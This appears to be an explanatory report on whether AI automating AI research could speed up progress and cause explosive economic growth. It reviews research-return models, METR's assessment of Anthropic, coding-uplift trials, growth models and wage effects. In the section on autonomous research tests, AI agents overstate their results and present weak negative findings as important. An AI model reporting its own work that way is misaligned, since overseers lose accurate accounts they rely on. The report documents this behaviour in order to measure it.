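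Progress can also stall when AI helps with only part of a process. If two necessary steps each use 50 units of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Almost all further gains must come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect this uneven progress to cause growth spurts, in which AI research accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the remaining bottleneck.

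The assumption that λ stays constant is also doubtful, because it implies that enough researchers could produce any pace of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them, and use the results to choose the next changes. AI experiments also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner.

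In Trammell's model, progress therefore depends on how quickly people or AI systems find better ways to divide and coordinate research. If these methods improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion is still possible but more gradual. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

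AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything existing copies know, and they can share code and results without training. Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-time gain, and that better judgement could speed up research even if the number of AIs doing it stayed the same. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a million of them may pursue much the same ideas. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem to find out when extra agents stop helping. Few researchers have studied this.

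### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the equation, making AI research labour cheaper has the same effect as making it better, because A measures efficiency. Ord says such a model describes a "labour explosion" and not really an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If AI can't do some essential part of the research, running more copies of it may not help.

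Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, so doing the same task better also counts as a gain in efficiency.

A software intelligence explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the speed-up. When AI can do 90% of tasks, the maximum speed-up is tenfold if companies need every task in fixed proportions, or about 370-fold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can replace another. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

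For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test. The central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people. This assumes that real research has a similar mix of task lengths, and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Both returns have to exceed one, as with λ/β.

| Kind of progress | Baseline return | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
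|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that met both conditions when Tadepalli varied the inputs across ranges chosen to reflect the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and learning its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model omits the need for chips to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to research, which could make one more likely.

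AI might also become extremely good at AI research without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. Ord says that even unlimited computing power might not produce good results on tasks whose answers nobody can reliably score. An infinite METR time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence, since an AI could reach one by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

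Training data is one reason AI might improve faster at AI research than in fields such as biology. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI can attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research also offers quick feedback, because an agent can change a program and measure the result. In biology, the result may depend on a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, regardless of how many AI researchers are available.

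## Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

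### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed a lot of unpublished data. According to METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

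The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, without Anthropic's latest internal models, was about 1.7. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

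A company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips, but METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement very uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI have been redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence for the faster pace, but they have to take METR's explanation largely on trust.

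Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz infers from this that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

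Anthropic's own public account, published in August, was more cautious, reporting a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

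The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

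### Google DeepMind's finding

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

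DeepMind's widely quoted figure is that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI was completing 91.3% of code changes by September, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) had involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction. DeepMind counted the remaining 88.1% as needing human help.

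This figure is weak evidence about speed. If an engineer gives an AI three short instructions and gets a finished change in an hour instead of a day, that change still counts toward the 88%. The steady capability index is much better evidence that DeepMind's progress was not accelerating.

In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term means AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not that it does so alone.

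Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old rate of progress. AI would then be a major cause of progress without speeding it up. The lab may also have sped up in the weeks between the two statements. One statement came from a safety report, where a company has some reason to play down acceleration, and the other came from an interview about its latest products, where it has some reason to promote its technology.

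The disagreement between METR and DeepMind is harder to explain, because both compared a capability index's recent growth with its past growth. They studied different companies, so perhaps Anthropic benefits more from its AI. But each company has its own index, and nobody has published a comparison of the two on the same benchmarks and dates.

### Giving AI the whole research problem

Another approach is to test how far AI gets on a research problem without human help. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

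Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such a method.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less clearly defined task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for running experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

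They gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

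The agents also had AI reviewers check their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found, and over dozens of rounds, none of the agents' own reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool, they saw nearly all the same failures.

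Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people still choose the problems and notice when a project has gone wrong. Agents have already outperformed human experts on narrower research tasks with a score to improve, such as training a small language model efficiently. The two tests suggest that the need for human judgement still limited the models they used, which were older than the strongest ones available by November.

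### Measuring coding uplift

Measuring coding uplift requires comparing how long a task takes with and without AI, but no one can do the same task for the first time under both conditions.

A randomised trial deals with this by using chance to decide who may use AI, or on which tasks. DX's *How much does AI impact development speed?* describes an early trial at Google in which developers took an average of 96 minutes to build a logging service with AI and 114 minutes without it. After adjusting for experience and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI made developers about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error.

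In METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. An 18% time saving is an uplift of 1 / 0.82, or about 1.22x.

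METR thought these estimates were probably too low, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. For example, if a programmer has two ten-hour jobs, one that AI could finish in an hour and one where it would be useless, and submits only the second, the trial will find no benefit. This bias gets worse as AI gets more useful. Developers who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long each task took.

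Staff surveys cover all of a person's work and the newest internal models, but they tend to overstate the speedup. A forum post, *wunan's Shortform*, reports that heavy users of AI at Anthropic estimated a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The post suggests that these numbers may be inflated, and a reply cites METR's first trial as a reason to disbelieve them. Heavy users are also the people most likely to benefit. An employee who gets AI to build a chart in ten minutes may count the five hours it would have taken by hand as time saved, even if nobody would have made the chart without AI.

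In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. The trials and the surveys also measured different people using different models at different times, so part of the gap between their results may be real.

A company can measure code output instead of asking people for their opinions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree.

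The assumption about quality is doubtful. In the comments on Kwa's post, one reader says AI lets their team test product ideas faster, but they find good ideas about as often as before. Eight times as much code could mean many more discarded experiments. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in spring 2026, estimates the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

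### From faster coding to faster progress

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much faster AI is improving. Coding is only part of research, researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software is only one reason models improve.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of staff time, of which 40 go on coding and 60 on reading, choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI makes the coding five times as fast, so it takes 8 hours instead of 40. The project now takes 68 hours, and

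researcher speed-up = 100 / 68 ≈ 1.47

Next, suppose that researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that the supply of computing power grows no faster than before. In a simple model that Cotra uses, the speed-up in software progress is then the square root of the speed-up in research labour, or about 1.21. Finally, suppose that half of the growth in capability comes from software and half from larger training runs. Only the software half has accelerated, so

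capability speed-up = (1.21 + 1) / 2 ≈ 1.11

A fivefold gain in coding has made AI improve about 11% faster. The table compares this with two other cases.

| What AI speeds up | Researchers | Software progress | Capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, fivefold | 1.47x | 1.21x | 1.11x |
| Coding, until it takes no time | 1.67x | 1.29x | 1.15x |
| All research work, ninefold | 9x | 3x | 2x |

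With these invented shares, no improvement in coding alone could come close to doubling the rate of progress. AI would also have to make researchers much faster at everything else. Starting from METR's estimate and slightly different assumptions, Cotra calculates that AI would initially have to speed up researchers by about four to nine times to double the rate. The required speedup rises as researchers use up the easier ideas, so Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold.

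Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to everyone at Anthropic living through ten working days for each day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine more colleagues, who would have to be briefed and would get in one another's way.

Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12x from internal models, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. But these self-reports have the same biases as the surveys and are far above the spring estimate of 1.6x. If the true figure is still near 1.6x, the same calculation gives a capability speed-up of only about 13%, too little for AI to be responsible for most of a doubling. Either AI has become far more useful to researchers within a few months, METR's estimate is too high, or the simple model leaves something out.

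More detailed measurements could help settle how much AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty research tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. If AI is making researchers ten times as fast, the ratings should be high for choosing and interpreting experiments as well as for writing code.

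## Whether automation makes economic growth explode

Even if AI research speeds up, the economy will grow faster only if better AI raises output in the rest of the economy. Past growth gives some reason to doubt that it will. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1880, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet spread. Jones considers it possible, though pessimistic, that AI will only keep that growth from slowing.

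Others think AI could raise growth about tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if annual world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

### Machines that build machines

Labour is the one major input that investment can't quickly increase. A company can order more lathes, but nobody can order more adults. If machines could do everything that workers do, labour would become another thing to invest in. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the extreme case as

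Y = A × K + B × L

where A is now the yearly output of a unit of capital and B is the yearly output of a worker. Workers still add something, but the economy can expand without them. Once machines produce nearly everything, its growth rate is

growth = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that people invest and d is the share of machines that wears out each year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the United States invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and has capital worth 2.5 years of output, so A is 0.4. With those figures, the formula gives ordinary growth of 3% a year. Growth of 30% would require an A of 1.75, meaning that a machine produces output worth its own cost in about seven months. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can replace workers and are also cheap compared with what they make.

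Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate how cheap. In their model, which has no technological progress at all, growth passes 30% a year if

share of output invested ≥ (cost of an AI worker ÷ $150,000)^0.7

They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs roughly $15,000, which makes the required investment share about 20%, close to what Western countries have invested in the past. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, though. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so after a decade AI workers would be roughly 16 times cheaper.

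Automated research would strengthen the effect, because new ideas make all machines more productive and a larger economy can pay for more research. This resembles the feedback within AI research, but across the whole economy. Ideas seem to get harder to find too quickly for research alone to sustain an acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimated return to research of 0.32 for the US economy, below the threshold of one. However, the returns to research and to machines add together, so machines need to contribute only 0.68, which they do if doubling the stock of machines raises output by at least 60%.

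Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities but conclude that automating production would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all economic tasks.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that anyone can run online, combines these mechanisms. Investment buys chips and pays for better hardware and software. The resulting effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers there are to do them. Those workers raise output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. Growth can then accelerate, unless energy limits, the cost of expanding quickly or the remaining human tasks hold it back.

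Because users choose the assumptions, GATE gives a range of possible paths rather than a single growth forecast. In its basic version, an all-knowing planner picks the investments that are best for consumers over the long run, so the results show what an economy could achieve. Real investors would probably fall short of that. Users can also include investors who doubt that AI will pay off or who ignore benefits to other people. Both options tend to reduce investment and slow automation. The model leaves out shortages of training data, new kinds of work, and productivity growth from anything other than AI.

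### Weak links

Farming has become much more productive, and its share of the economy has fallen towards zero. When food gets cheaper, people spend most of the savings on things that are still expensive, such as nursing and teaching, rather than on more food. Growth then comes to depend on how fast those services improve. This is called Baumol's cost disease, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies it to AI. If every task is essential and one can't easily replace another, the tasks that people still do become weak links that limit total output.

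The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. If it is 0.5, the output of two equally important tasks is

Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

where x and y are the amounts of each. Suppose a hospital ward needs paperwork (x) and nursing (y), and both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then makes paperwork effectively unlimited. The term 1/x disappears and output doubles to 2. If the clerks retrain as nurses, y rises to 2 and output reaches 4.

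With ten tasks, nine of them unlimited, output rises tenfold if the workers stay where they were. If all of them move to the tenth task, it rises a hundredfold. In general, if f is the share of tasks that still need people and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay put

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) if workers move

| Elasticity | Half of tasks, workers stay | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers stay | 90% of tasks, workers move |
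|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 215 | 2,154 |

The two sides use different figures from this table. Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold figure to argue that growth could explode even if people still did a tenth of all tasks. A hundredfold rise over 20 years is growth of 26% a year. But this requires a vast supply of AI labour. If AI only increased the input to each automated task tenfold, and workers didn't switch tasks, output would rise about fivefold instead of tenfold.

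Jones and Tonetti assume that workers stay in their current tasks. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20% with their preferred elasticity of 0.3. But if the people and equipment freed by this automation could all move to the remaining tasks, the same formula would give nearly 80%. GATE includes both extremes, with displaced workers either moving smoothly to other tasks or leaving the labour force for good. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

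They also disagree about the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti reply that these studies overstate how easily one *task* can replace another, because they also count firms that hand a task from a worker to a machine. This is a good reason to prefer a lower number, but it doesn't show that 0.3 is right.

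Computers are the best historical evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's remark that the computing power on a desk today is about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that half-century. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. This decline is expected when the elasticity is below one, because the price of something abundant then falls faster than its use grows.

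Erdil and Besiroglu accept that, judging by history, a typical new technology is unlikely to cause explosive growth. They argue that AI able to replace workers would be an exception, because no earlier technology let investment multiply the supply of labour. Computers automated some tasks and left the rest to people, whereas this kind of AI would do those too.

### How fast the last human tasks disappear

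Both sides' models can produce explosive growth once people are no longer essential to any task, so much depends on how quickly that happens. One illustrative case has an elasticity of 0.5, workers who move freely, and AI taking over one percentage point of today's tasks each year.

| Share of tasks automated | Time taken | Rise in output | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 50 years | 4-fold | 2.8% |
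| 50% to 90% | 40 years | 25-fold | 8.4% |
| 90% to 99% | 9 years | 100-fold | 67% |

Automation proceeds at a constant pace, but nearly all the growth comes at the end, when each step removes one of the few remaining bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that automation will be too gradual for growth to explode.

Aghion and colleagues show that if AI instead takes over 2% of the *remaining* human tasks each year, the same formula gives steady growth of about 4% for ever. Growth would not speed up, even though after a century people would be doing only 13% of today's tasks.

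Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses have automated an average of 1.7% of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2% a year between 1987 and 2017. They calculate that without new automation after 1950, US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth since then.

Jones and Tonetti obtained the automation rates by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement", and their findings are sensitive to it. In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Halving the automation rate cuts that figure to 0.1 points.

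Jones and Tonetti's simulations include automation of research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at the old growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. (Jones presented a newer run in May 2026 that reached 13%.) Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

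Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than in even the fastest of these scenarios. This is a fair challenge, because people did most of the inventing during the computer industry's record, and AI that could take over many kinds of work at once might not follow the same pattern. But computing was already an unusually fast industry, and much of the remaining work is physical.

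### Forecasts for the next ten years

Economists who forecast AI's effect over a single decade often use a much simpler method. They multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the saving on each. In the version that Daron Acemoglu published in 2024,

TFP gain = exposed tasks × share worth automating × cost saving × labour share

The formula includes the labour share because the saving applies only to what firms pay workers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got an answer ten times as high. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both forecasts' inputs side by side. The last column below shows Acemoglu's forecast with only that row's input changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

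| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68. Aghion and Bunel think that three times as many tasks are exposed to AI, that about twice the share of those is worth automating, and that automating each one saves 50% more. Each difference is moderate, but the formula multiplies them, which produces a tenfold gap. Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 to build scenarios that range even more widely, from 0.12 to 2.10 points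 a year.

The formula is useful for a decade in which AI makes existing work somewhat cheaper, but it can't produce explosive growth with any inputs. If AI affected every task, all of them were worth automating, and the labour cost fell to zero, the formula would give a gain of 57% using Aghion and Bunel's labour share, or 4.6% a year for ten years. It has no term for machines that build more machines, or for AI that makes new discoveries. A low estimate from it is therefore evidence about the near future if AI stays much like today's, but little evidence about what would follow full automation.

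### Energy, chips, robots, rules and preferences

Natural resources must eventually limit growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that they will do so soon, since people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu's more conservative figure leaves room for energy use to grow a thousandfold. Even if output needed as much energy per dollar as today, it could grow by 30% a year for 26 years before reaching that limit. Built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, so if output also needed as much built-up land per dollar as today, it could grow at that rate for about 16 years.

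Scarce resources might still slow growth long before they run out. In a simple model that Trammell and Korinek use,

growth = TFP growth ÷ income share of inputs that can't expand

Today those inputs are mainly labour and land, which receive about 67% of income, so TFP growth of 1% supports output growth of 1.5%. Natural resources alone receive less than 5%, so if machines replaced labour, the same TFP growth would support output growth of 20%. This result depends on the resource share staying small. If resources proved hard to replace, their share would rise as machines became plentiful, and growth would slow.

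The speed of construction may limit growth more than the amount of sunlight does. Explosive growth requires the stock of factories, power stations and computers to grow by about 30% a year. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% and briefly reached 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this close enough to make 30% feasible with AI's help. Their view is optimistic, because China could copy equipment that already existed elsewhere, while a world growing at 30% would have to invent much of its own.

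Chips were a clear constraint when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the US labour force. They argue that firms would respond by making more chips and using them more efficiently. That is a reasonable answer for a forecast covering decades, but not for a forecast of explosive growth the year after AI becomes capable enough.

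Their $15,000 AI worker also lacks a body. Adding an industrial robot at $100,000, a price they cite for spot welding, would raise the share of output that people had to invest from 20% to over 80%. This probably overstates the problem, because a robot that worked nights could replace several people and mass production should make robots cheaper. Still, the calculation suggests that explosive growth depends on cheap robots as well as capable software.

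Governments could restrict the training of AI, or require people to remain in charge in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because it would have to hold for decades, in most of the world, against huge incentives to break it. They point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers often got both out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans.

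However, rules can slow growth even if they only protect a few weak links from automation for long enough. If a quarter of tasks stayed human and the elasticity were one third, automating the rest would raise output eightfold. Output would grow 23% a year if this took a decade, but only 5% a year if regulation stretched it over 40 years.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives governments another reason to intervene. It argues that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because people tend to produce and consume more when production becomes more efficient. Better technology might reduce the damage per dollar of output, but if output doubled every three years, the damage per dollar would have to halve every three years just to keep total damage from rising.

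People may also insist that other people do certain jobs, but this is more likely to end a boom than to prevent one. Fans still pay to watch human chess players, though computers play far better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference applies to 5–10% of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise more than two-thousandfold. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, keeping 10% of tasks for people would limit the rise to 27-fold, or 18% a year if it takes 20 years. After that, growth would depend on how fast people improved at the jobs they had kept.

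### What separates 1%, 5% and 30%

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it largely to whether forecasters expect AGI, and note that the low estimates consider only recent models. Both explanations are partly right, but forecasters who agree that AGI is coming could still disagree widely about growth, as the surveyed economists' modest growth forecasts under rapid AI progress suggest. Growth depends most on how fast AI takes over the tasks that still need people, and whether it ever takes over all of them.

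This table shows the share of *remaining* human tasks that AI must take over each year to sustain a given growth rate, assuming automated tasks become practically unlimited and workers can move.

| Yearly growth | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 12% | 17% |

With an elasticity of 0.3, the historical automation rate of 1.7% gives growth of about 2.5%, close to the actual figure. Growth of 5% would need automation at twice that pace, a little slower than in the computer industry. Growth of 30% would need about four times the computer industry's pace across the whole economy, including building sites and kindergartens, and machines cheap enough to do the work. The forecast in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, 10% a year by 2035, falls between those last two growth rates. The speakers joked that economists would find it insanely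 high and AI researchers insanely low.

GDP would be a late and unreliable guide to whether growth will explode or weak links will hold it back. Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. In the slower of the Jones and Tonetti simulations, a future with full automation and one with permanent human tasks look the same for the next 75 years. Measuring the share of tasks that firms automate each year would show a difference much sooner. If that share rose from 2% to 5% and then 10%, and included physical work, the case for explosive growth would be much stronger. If automation spread quickly through office work and then stalled, weak links would be the better explanation.

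Another useful measure is the share of the economy's income that goes to AI and the machines it runs. If weak links last, this share should eventually fall as AI gets cheaper, as the share for computers did after 2000. With full automation, it should keep rising towards 100%. A few years of data wouldn't show which is happening, because computers' share also rose in the late 1990s, from 3.7% to 4.3%, before it fell.

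## What rapid automation would do to wages and jobs

Even very fast growth would not guarantee higher wages. When machines take over a task, the people who did it have to compete for other work, which pushes pay down. The machines also make that task's output cheap and plentiful, which raises demand for the tasks that still need people and pushes pay up. Automation makes capital more profitable, and if investors respond by building many more machines, the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but if machines stay scarce, their owners keep more of the gain.

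### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how these effects can raise wages for a long time and then lower them. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below some level of complexity, which rises as AI progresses.

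If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that scarce tasks hold back output, their model gives

output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = output² × (1 − a)²

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of machinery. Output and wages both equal 1 when people do everything, and K = 10 means enough machinery to do the work of ten workforces. The table keeps K at 10.

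| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

(The formulas apply until machines can do about 91% of tasks. After that, some people work alongside machines on the same tasks, earn what an equivalent machine would earn, and stay at a wage of 1.)

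As the share of tasks machines can do goes from 70% to 90%, output rises by half but the wage falls by three quarters. The same workers have to share a third as many tasks, so each extra worker adds much less. More machinery can postpone the fall. If the amount of machinery, K, were 100, the wage at 90% would be about 30 instead of 1.2. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are, because no task needs a person.

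Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and they simulate it under four assumptions about the speed of automation.

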